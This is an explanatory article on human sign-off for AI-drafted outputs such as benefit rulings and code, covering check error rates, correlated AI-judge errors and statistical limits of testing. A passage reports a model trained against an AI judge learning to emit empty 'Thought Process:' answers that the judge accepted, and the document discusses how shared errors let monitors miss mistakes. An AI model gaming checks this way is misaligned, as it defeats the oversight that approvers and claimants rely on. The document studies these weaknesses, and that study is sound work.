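# Human accountability for AI output that automated checks cannot certify as error-free

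## What counts as a consequential output, a check and an approver

Human accountability for AI output is the practice of making an identified person answer for a text, decision or program that an AI system produced. Some version of it applies to lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs, doctors who act on an AI system's diagnosis, officials who sign AI-drafted benefit rulings and programmers who deploy AI-written code. Many of these outputs first pass through software checks, which reduce errors but, outside a few narrow formal settings, cannot show that none remain. The person who signs off on the output is accountable for any remaining errors.

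### From draft to effect

*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026) describes a Google-run tool that the state's employment agency was preparing to use on appeals over unemployment benefits. A referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, still holds the hearing and takes the evidence. The tool then reviews the record and documents, looks up the relevant Nevada law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, work that otherwise takes ten minutes to several hours. The referee has to sign off on the ruling.

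The ruling is a consequential output, meaning an AI-produced text, decision or program that changes someone's rights, health, money or safety once it takes effect. A bad draft harms nobody until it is signed. The signed ruling decides whether a person gets paid, and a court may be unable to undo it. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told the technology news site Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own on questions of fact. A ruling that rests on a fact the AI invented could therefore stand.

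Legislators tend to define consequential outputs more narrowly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a "consequential decision" by subject: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The statute applies where an automated output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects its outcome. It excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate or draft information for human review. A tool that writes whole rulings probably does not fit that exception, since a draft ruling recommends a result, but lawyers could dispute this. Colorado's list does not include a faulty program or a false citation in a court brief, though either can cause serious harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and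 Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

An automated check usually comes between the draft and the signature. A check is any test, rule, proof checker or AI judge that accepts or rejects an output without a person. A simple one confirms that every statute a ruling cites exists. Nevada also ran the tool on old appeals before launch and found that it sometimes referred to the wrong law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says the agency has fixed these faults. This was a trial of the tool, whereas a check judges each new output as it arrives.

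Every check needs a specification, a written statement of what an output must satisfy. One sentence is enough to specify a program that sorts a list, but nobody can write a complete specification for a benefit ruling, because eligibility may depend on whether a witness was believable or a reason for quitting was good enough. People therefore have to decide beforehand what to check. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, has a person state the claims and acceptance conditions before the run, and accept or reject the verdicts at the end.

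Some checks are AI models, which raises the problem of correlated errors, mistakes that several models or checks tend to make on the same items. In the extreme case, a model reviews its own work. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that self-checking cannot find the errors a model makes consistently.

The approver is the identified person who must agree before an output takes effect. The more familiar phrase "human in the loop" is much broader. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use it for an individual who takes part in one particular decision made together with an algorithm, as distinct from a human "on the loop", who oversees the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts the arrangements by how much the person does, from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the endpoint, to involved interaction. An approver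 who sees only the finished draft performs a single action at the endpoint.

Software teams use the same chain. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) follows a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own) as it takes on a task, writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared program. A developer reads the change, approves it and merges it. If the program later fails, the stored approval proves that somebody with authority acted, but not what that person understood. Farrag and Saber also compared the documentation of four coding tools with the vendors' terms of service. They found that one tool, Cursor, can evaluate a change itself and record the result as an approval, although its terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the suggestion. By the definitions above, Cursor is then an automated check,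 and the change has no approver.

Approval is nominal when a person signs off without the time, information or authority to refuse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists four causes: the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or cannot stop it. Colorado's statute describes nearly the opposite. Its "meaningful human review" calls for a trained reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, considers the primary evidence, knows the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output".

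That last requirement is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This is a separate problem from nominal approval because it can affect a reviewer with plenty of time and full authority. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, raised this worry about the Nevada referees.

### An agency with 10,000 decisions a month

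Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to draft 10,000 decisions a month, and 5% of the drafts, or 500, are wrong. A draft is wrong if its result for the claimant differs from the one a careful officer would reach with the full file and the correct law. Some wrong drafts refuse money to people who qualify, and others grant it to people who do not.

An automated check runs on every draft. It stops 90% of the wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check lets through, is 10%. It also stops 2% of the right ones, which wastes staff time. A caseworker decides the stopped cases by hand, and an approver signs the rest before the agency pays or refuses.

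The 10% is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong drafts that the check accepts. The chance that an approved decision is wrong is a different figure, the residual error rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong. That rate also depends on how many drafts were wrong to begin with, so the same check leaves a smaller share of errors among accepted outputs when the drafting model is good than when it is poor.

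The figures are invented but not extreme. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, which would allow twice as many wrong drafts as the example does. The example is unrealistic in treating its 5% and 90% as known. A real agency has to estimate both rates from cases that people have rechecked, and those people make mistakes too.

### Three claims about error

If the agency's director tells the legislature that the check works, the statement may mean that the error rate fell, that the error rate is below a stated bound, or that a given decision contains no error. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

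The example agency can truthfully say that its error rate fell, because a smaller share of the decisions that pass the check is wrong than of the drafts that went in. Harm can still increase if the number of decisions grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors do serious harm, describes a review agency whose applications triple because developers now work with AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half. If the same changes happened at the benefits agency, it would have 30,000 drafts a month with an error rate of 2.5%, or 750 wrong drafts instead of 500. A director who reported only the rate would report an improvement, even though 250 more people a month would have a wrong draft in their file.

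A stated bound requires more, because somebody has to name a number, the set of cases it covers, the standard for "wrong" and, where staff checked only a sample, how confident they are that the number holds for the rest. Nevada's 90 percent is a bound of this kind, and a fairly loose one. The tool met the standard if state workers deemed nine in ten of its decisions correct, so an error that the workers shared with the tool would count as a success. A tool that gets exactly nine in ten test appeals right also may not do as well on the next thousand. The state seems to have recognized this problem, since it wanted the true accuracy to be a bit higher than the contract's figure.

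An average accuracy rate does not establish that a particular output is free of errors. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, reports on a wealth-management firm whose chatbot answered 92% of queries correctly. A client who receives one answer cannot tell from that rate whether the answer is correct, so somebody has to check it to find out.

Certification is a justified statement that a property holds, either for every case (by proof) or up to a stated error rate and confidence (by statistics). A proof can cover every output, but only for the property that the specification describes, so a ruling can satisfy a written rule and still get the claimant's job history wrong. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* strictly forbids calling a statistical result a proof. This rule helps prevent misunderstandings, such as an official telling a claimant's lawyer that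 the agency had "verified" a refusal because the check had accepted it.

An official may still sign a ruling because the error rate is low, and may be right to. The official is then accepting a small risk on someone else's behalf, which is different from finding the ruling correct. The difference matters if the ruling turns out to be wrong and the claimant asks why the official signed it.

### Who caused it, who explains and who pays

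Suppose a referee signs an AI-drafted ruling that refuses benefits to a laid-off cook because the draft relied on a repealed rule. The draft and the signature together caused the refusal, so the tool and the referee are both causally responsible. The referee also has answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to those affected or to an authority, and so must explain the refusal to the cook and defend it before a court. Liability, the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm, falls on the state, which has to pay the cook the missing money. In this case the tool has neither duty, and the referee does not have to pay.

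Accountability is a wider term than liability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be legal. A minister may have to resign, or an official may be criticised in the press. Liability is only one possible consequence, so someone can be fully accountable without owing damages.

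Bovens also treats accountability as happening after the fact. An approver signs before the output takes effect. The signature helps settle in advance who will have to explain the output, but that person may not be able to. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that an AI-assisted decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, often controlled by different organisations. Company logs often leave out the model version, the instructions it received or the documents it retrieved, so the organisation that owes the explanation may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

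*Hart on Responsibility* examines four senses of responsibility that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier distinguished: role, causal, liability and capacity. Two of these have already come up. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, such as a captain's duties to a ship, and it explains how a person can be responsible for something they did not personally do. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand and control what one is doing.

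### One decision or the whole system

The best-known statement on computers and accountability is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". It circulates online as a photograph of a page said to come from a 1979 IBM training manual, but its origin is poorly documented. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose author said that the page came from internal IBM training in 1979 and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Another enthusiast, Jonty Wareing, asked IBM's corporate archives about the page, and a staff member searched several times without finding it. Branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

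The evidence for the date and the source is therefore an image and the word of the person who posted it. Bonderud's article on IBM's website adds little, because it opens with the line and credits it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without citing a document. The page may well be genuine, since nothing in the story is implausible, but the evidence only justifies saying that the line is "attributed to" a 1979 IBM training manual.

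Section 2 of the United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefit decision to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". It does not require an official to approve the individual decision. According to a commentary in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the section presumes that humans are responsible for the operation of the computers, and Parliament passed it long before large language models were in common use.

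The Nevada referee must be able to explain why a particular claimant lost, while the officer described in the Act must be able to explain why the agency uses the system at all, how often and for whom it goes wrong, and what would make the agency switch it off. A referee who reads one file after another may never notice that the tool fails most often on seasonal workers, for example, and an officer with excellent monthly statistics may have no idea what happened to the cook. Crootof and her co-authors define the human in the loop in terms of single decisions because lawmakers think that way, but they criticise the definition for leaving out the many other ways people shape an automated system. They advise lawmakers to specify what the person is there for, because correcting errors and being accountable for them are separate roles, and some roles may conflict.

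The two jobs also take different amounts of time. Human review in Nevada can add 10 to 30 minutes to an appeal. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 drafts a month would take about 1,700 to 5,000 hours, or roughly 10 to 30 people working full time. An officer responsible for the system could have staff review a random sample of 300 decisions in 50 to 150 hours. They would learn a good deal about the error rate, but not whether any particular claimant outside the sample got a correct decision.

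## Why errors remain after automated checks

The benefits agency's check stops nine in ten wrong drafts, yet the approver still receives wrong decisions every month. To work out how many, let p be the share of drafts that are right, τ the true acceptance rate, meaning the share of right drafts that the check lets through, and f the false acceptance rate. Of all drafts, a share pτ is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. Dividing the wrong part by everything that passes gives:

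residual error rate = (1 − p)f / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

At the agency, 95% of draft decisions are right (p = 0.95), and the automated checks pass 98% of the right drafts (τ = 0.98) and 10% of the wrong ones (f = 0.10). Out of 10,000 drafts, 9,310 of the 9,500 right ones pass, along with 50 of the 500 wrong ones. The approver therefore receives 9,360 drafts, of which about 0.53%, or roughly one in 187, are wrong.

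Before the check there are 19 right drafts for every wrong one, and after it there are 186. The check multiplies the odds that a draft is right by τ/f, or 9.8, and would do the same for better or worse drafts if τ and f stayed the same. If the model got only 80% of cases right, the same check would leave an error rate of 2.5%. At the original odds of 19 to 1, accepting every right draft (τ = 1) would barely help, since the error rate would still be 0.52%. The error rate reaches zero only if the model never errs or the check never accepts an error.

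The agency could make the check stricter, but a stricter check usually stops more right drafts too. Suppose f halves to 5% while the share of right drafts stopped rises from 2% to 10%. Then 25 wrong decisions pass instead of 50, but caseworkers have to decide 1,425 cases by hand instead of 640. If nobody picks up the stopped cases, a stricter check can do more harm than good. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied an AI model that judges proposed repairs to real software faults. When the repair tool had one attempt at each fault, filtering its repairs through the judge lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and the tool had no second attempt to replace them.

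### Why the drafts contain errors at all

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this stage would produce false statements even if every training text were true. Their proof uses the model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining, its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes. Sorting works well for spelling because it follows patterns, but badly for birthdays because they don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai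 and colleagues also list more ordinary causes, such as falsehoods in the training text and questions unlike anything in it.

Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know, but most tests give no credit for that, so a model that guesses scores higher. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, accuracy cannot reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but errors are not inevitable in principle because a model can decline to answer those questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when their two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, much as they would have under a stricter check. An agency that must decide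 every claim can accept an abstention only if a caseworker can take over.

### What tests and AI judges let through

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, contains the most complete collection of false acceptance rates. It covers checks that developers use to reward models during training, so most of its evidence comes from mathematics and programming. The table combines some of the review's figures with Iyengar's. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

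| Check | What it judged | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule comparing the final answer with a key | MATH-500 answers | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI verifier | MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores solutions | Right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
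| A weak AI judge with a marking scheme | Medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
| A weak AI judge with a marking scheme | Science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| One of eight AI judges, picked at random | Llama-3.1-70B's MATH-500 answers | 49–51% | 7% | Iyengar |
| HumanEval's original unit tests | Programs by Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | not given | Iyengar |
| HumanEval's original unit tests | Programs by GPT-4o | 31% | not given | Iyengar |

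The share of wrong answers that checks accept varies widely, even on the same problems. A rule with an answer key accepted none of the wrong MATH-500 answers, while the AI verifier accepted a third of them. In Iyengar's data, a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of all the wrong answers. A benefit ruling has no answer key, so an agency would have to rely on AI judges for everything beyond simple facts such as dates and citations. The 10% in the example is therefore at the favourable end of what researchers have measured, although none of these studies covered benefit rulings.

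The measurements also contain errors. On MBPP, another set of programming exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers inspected such programs, only about half were actually wrong.

The review's highest figures come from trick inputs, not ordinary wrong answers. Researchers gave AI judges answers with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A drafting tool would not normally produce such answers, but a model can learn to if its developers train it to give answers the judge accepts. In one such training run, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". If a vendor trains a drafting model against the same check that later screens its drafts, the agency should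 expect more false acceptances than a test on another model's drafts would suggest.

### What the misses have in common

Some wrong outputs pass because the check doesn't test the property that is wrong. Unit tests cover only a few inputs, so they miss faults that appear only on other inputs. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. In a set of logic puzzles that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to find a general rule, but the check tested only whether each example got the right label. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. Similarly, a check on benefit rulings that confirms only that every cited statute exists would accept a real statute that is irrelevant to the case.

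Other errors pass because the check compares the output with faulty reference data. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, about 20% of the labels in a widely used set of marked mathematical reasoning steps, and 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. If the agency's table of current rules still contains the repealed rule that cost the laid-off cook the benefits, the check will confirm the citation. The agency also will not notice the problem by measuring f if it uses the same table to decide which drafts were wrong.

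The hardest errors to catch are the plausible ones, which can get through even when the check looks at the right property and the reference is sound. A draft might say that the cook quit in March after a dispute, when the file shows a layoff in March and a dispute in January. An AI judge that reads for coherence may well accept it. There is some evidence that judges respond to wording as well as substance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with models that score reasoning step by step, in which rephrasing the answers erased 43% of the score improvement from training.

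### Trying again until something passes

The agency could tell the model to redraft each of the 640 stopped cases until a draft passes, instead of sending them to caseworkers. This would save a good deal of work, but the resulting decisions would be no more reliable than the first drafts that passed.

Take a single case, and let s be the chance that any one draft passes, whether right or wrong, so that s = pτ + (1 − p)f. After N independent attempts, the chance that at least one draft has passed is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows. The chance that an accepted draft is right is pτ/s, and it is the same on the first attempt as on the hundredth. The chance of ending up with a right decision is the product:

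chance of success after N attempts = (pτ/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts raise the second factor up to 1 but don't change the first. Iyengar calls pτ/s the precision ceiling. It equals 1 minus the residual error rate, or about 99.47% with the agency's figures.

That figure is right only if all cases are equally hard, but the stopped cases are not typical and include many that are difficult for the model. For a case that the model gets right one time in five, the ceiling is 71%, so redrafting until something passes produces a wrong decision 29% of the time. For a case that it never gets right, any draft that passes is wrong. When a draft is stopped, the agency at least learns that something may be wrong, but it loses that warning if the model redrafts until something passes.

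The idea of the ceiling comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the unit tests. No number of attempts is enough if the weak model's passing programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. They then counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a faulty one that passed as a loss of up to 8. Even ignoring the compute used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because exercises that needed many attempts tended to be the ones where a faulty program passed. For some weak models, the best number was zero.

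Iyengar shows that producing a right answer can be much easier than picking it out. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems and got at least one right answer on 98% of them. Its most frequent answer was right on only about 43%. Mixing Llama-3-8B with Google's Gemma-7B added only 1.6 percentage points, because the two models struggled with largely the same problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing them would have added 5.

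### Better models make errors that are harder to catch

Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its wrong programs that passed the original tests (rank correlation 0.97). That share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. All 17 models are old by late-2026 standards, so the trend matters more than the exact percentages.

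Stroebl and colleagues report more "false positives" from weaker models, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is the residual error rate. That rate can be lower for a stronger model even if tests miss a larger share of its wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are wrong, and the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones and all the right ones. Then 4 of the 24 programs that pass are wrong, or 17%. A strong model gets only 10 wrong, but the tests accept 30% of those, so 3 of its 93 passing programs are wrong, or about 3%. The strong model is clearly the better choice, but its residual error rate is almost six times what it would be if the tests still caught 95% of wrong programs.

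Automated checks likely catch a weak model's mistakes more easily because those mistakes are crude. A program that crashes fails any test, while one that mishandles a rare input fails only a test that uses that input. AI checks that have no answer key can also miss more of a strong model's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a check accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a strong one.

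Some checks score each answer and accept those above a threshold, which the check's owner can adjust. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger version's wrong answers than the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each version so that 90% of its right answers passed, that number fell to 9, no more than expected by chance. Unit tests have no such threshold, so somebody has to write more of them to catch more errors.

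The benefits agency's 10% therefore applies only to a particular drafting model used with a particular check, and the agency has to measure f again whenever it changes the model. Suppose it buys a model that gets only 1% of cases wrong, but the check misses half of the model's errors. Of 100 wrong drafts, 50 would pass, as many as before. Stopped cases would fall from 640 to about 250, and the agency might conclude that the new model had solved the problem.

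### Adding a second check

Suppose the agency adds a second check that also misses 10% of wrong drafts. If the two checks fail independently, the second catches 45 of the 50 wrong drafts that the first one missed, and 5 remain. If it instead misses 60% of those 50, 30 remain. Its overall miss rate can still be 10% in that case, if it misses only 20 of the 450 wrong drafts that the first check caught, for a total of 50 out of 500. A vendor could truthfully quote 10% in either case, so the agency has to test the two checks together.

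Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checks have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes on wrong items, the share of wrong items that both accept is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)) √(f₂(1 − f₂))

With both rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of zero gives 5 wrong decisions, the same as multiplying the two rates, and the case with 30 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the verdicts of open models on false claims. At that level, 16 wrong decisions would get through, about three times as many as with zero correlation but far fewer than 50.

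*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of such errors, covers more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs were different.

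The 60% from the leaderboard and the 60% in the agency example measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas the agency needs to know how often the second check fails when the first one has. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. The study does show directly that models overrated weaker models when marking their work, particularly those from their own company. This happened because a judge that makes the same error as the model it is marking counts the wrong answer as right.

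Correlated errors can also lead several decision-makers to misjudge the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. But an applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on the next employer's model to correct the mistake.

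### When more judges make things worse

Requiring a draft to pass every check can only reduce the number of wrong drafts that get through, although it also blocks more correct ones. Many systems instead take a majority vote among several AI judges, which can let more errors through.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation carry about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Better ways of combining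 the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are matters of opinion, and the figures probably overstate the problem for clear factual questions.

Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges favour. If three in four judges would accept a wrong answer, a single randomly chosen judge will pass it 75% of the time, and a large panel deciding by majority vote will pass it almost every time.

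Replacing a single judge with a majority vote can lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar proves that, on a given task where the model can keep trying until an answer passes, precision falls exactly when the vote multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. In a worked example, the model is right 40% of the time and a single judge accepts 90% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, so 56% of accepted answers are right. With a large panel, the acceptance rate stays at 90% for right answers but rises to 60% for wrong ones, so only half of the accepted answers are right.

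The effect is smaller in real data. On MATH-500, using nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, in relative terms. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but average precision barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by up to 4.8 points. The same eight extra judges thus gave useful second opinions on GPQA but almost none on MATH-500. The agency could find out whether they would help with its own cases only by testing the panel on cases whose answers it knows.

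Newer judges share errors as well. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three current language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a cheap model of a different design that returns only probabilities. On the errors that Jev made with most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Part of this overlap may come from a shared tendency to mark low, since the models gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the graded scales. Combinations in which Jev judged first and passed its doubtful cases to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. They did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as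 Jev.

### Looking for errors that two checks share

The agency knows which case to look at when two checks disagree, but nothing draws attention to an error that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models and five collections of claims to try to find such errors without knowing the right answers.

The first method gives both models a claim and its opposite. The agency might ask whether the cook was laid off before 1 March, and separately whether the cook was laid off on or after 1 March. Exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, and the agency can establish this without knowing the date. Counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the number of shared errors. On three of the collections, between 8% and 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were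 false, and the method could certify between 2% and 11%. The rest were mostly cases in which at least one model had consistently accepted the wrong statement and rejected the right one, which the method cannot distinguish from a correct answer.

Choosing checks from different companies is a common remedy, but in this study each model's accuracy mattered more than its origin. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another measure it rose slightly. An agency would therefore do better to replace a weak second check with a more accurate one than with one that simply comes from a different company.

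Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. It uses the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while processing a claim. Of the 10% of claims it ranked highest, 31 to 48% were false, compared with 5 to 18% of a random selection, so it could save an approver a lot of reading. But the detector needs access to this activity in both models, which customers of commercial AI services rarely have, and it was much less accurate on subjects outside its training data. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one higher 82% of the time on familiar subjects and about 65% of the time on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. An agency would therefore have to train the detector on the agency's own past decisions, after people had identified which were wrong.

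## What a clean test record can prove

The benefits agency can have staff redo a random sample of the decisions its check accepted, to look for errors. Suppose they redo 300 of the month's 9,360 accepted decisions and find no errors. The true error rate among all the accepted decisions could still be close to 1%.

### The rule of three

If a share p of the accepted decisions is wrong, a decision picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean sample becomes less likely as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

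(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% means that an auditor who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this agency's error rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what was known before the audit.

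For 300 clean decisions the bound is about 1%, so the month's batch could contain about 90 wrong decisions. The example batch contains 50, and the audit would miss all of them about one time in five, since (1 − 50/9,360)^300 is 0.20. Staff would have to redo about 540 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 90 to 270 hours at Nevada's pace. If they found one error among 300, the bound would rise only to about 1.6%, so the two results are similar evidence, although a director would probably much rather report the clean one.

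| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

People often trust much shorter records. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when an AI agent may act without asking first, considers a rule that frees the agent after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They were also collected while a person reviewed each action, but the operator needs to know how often the agent fails without review. Failures add up even at a much lower rate. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions will fail about five times in 1,000, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

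The agency also needs a larger sample if an output can be wrong in several ways and it wants a bound on each. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven properties that software reading financial documents must get right, including the amount, the currency and the period. To have 95% confidence that all seven bounds hold, an auditor can divide the 5% allowance for error by seven. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 4.9, and 300 clean checks of each property support a bound of about 1.6% instead of 1%.

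### One failure in a billion

Aircraft control software has to meet a far stricter standard than benefit rulings. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines how long engineers would have to test a system to show that its probability of failing on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. If engineers test n copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10 billion hours divided by n.

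| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These tests are the shortest possible because they stop at the first failure, but a single failure gives only a rough estimate. Butler and Finelli add that engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. A test without any failures would take even longer, since the rule of three requires three billion clean missions, or 30 billion hours. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) also find that, for programs in general, sampling alone needs about three billion failure-free runs to certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence.

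Three billion test runs would take about five weeks if each took a millisecond and a computer could recognise a wrong result. Butler and Finelli accept that this kind of testing is feasible for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But a flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so engineers cannot test it much faster than it flies. Benefit rulings are difficult to test because a person has to work out the correct answer. However, nobody demands an error rate as low as one in a billion for them, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 500 to 1,500 hours of review.

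Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight-control target, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

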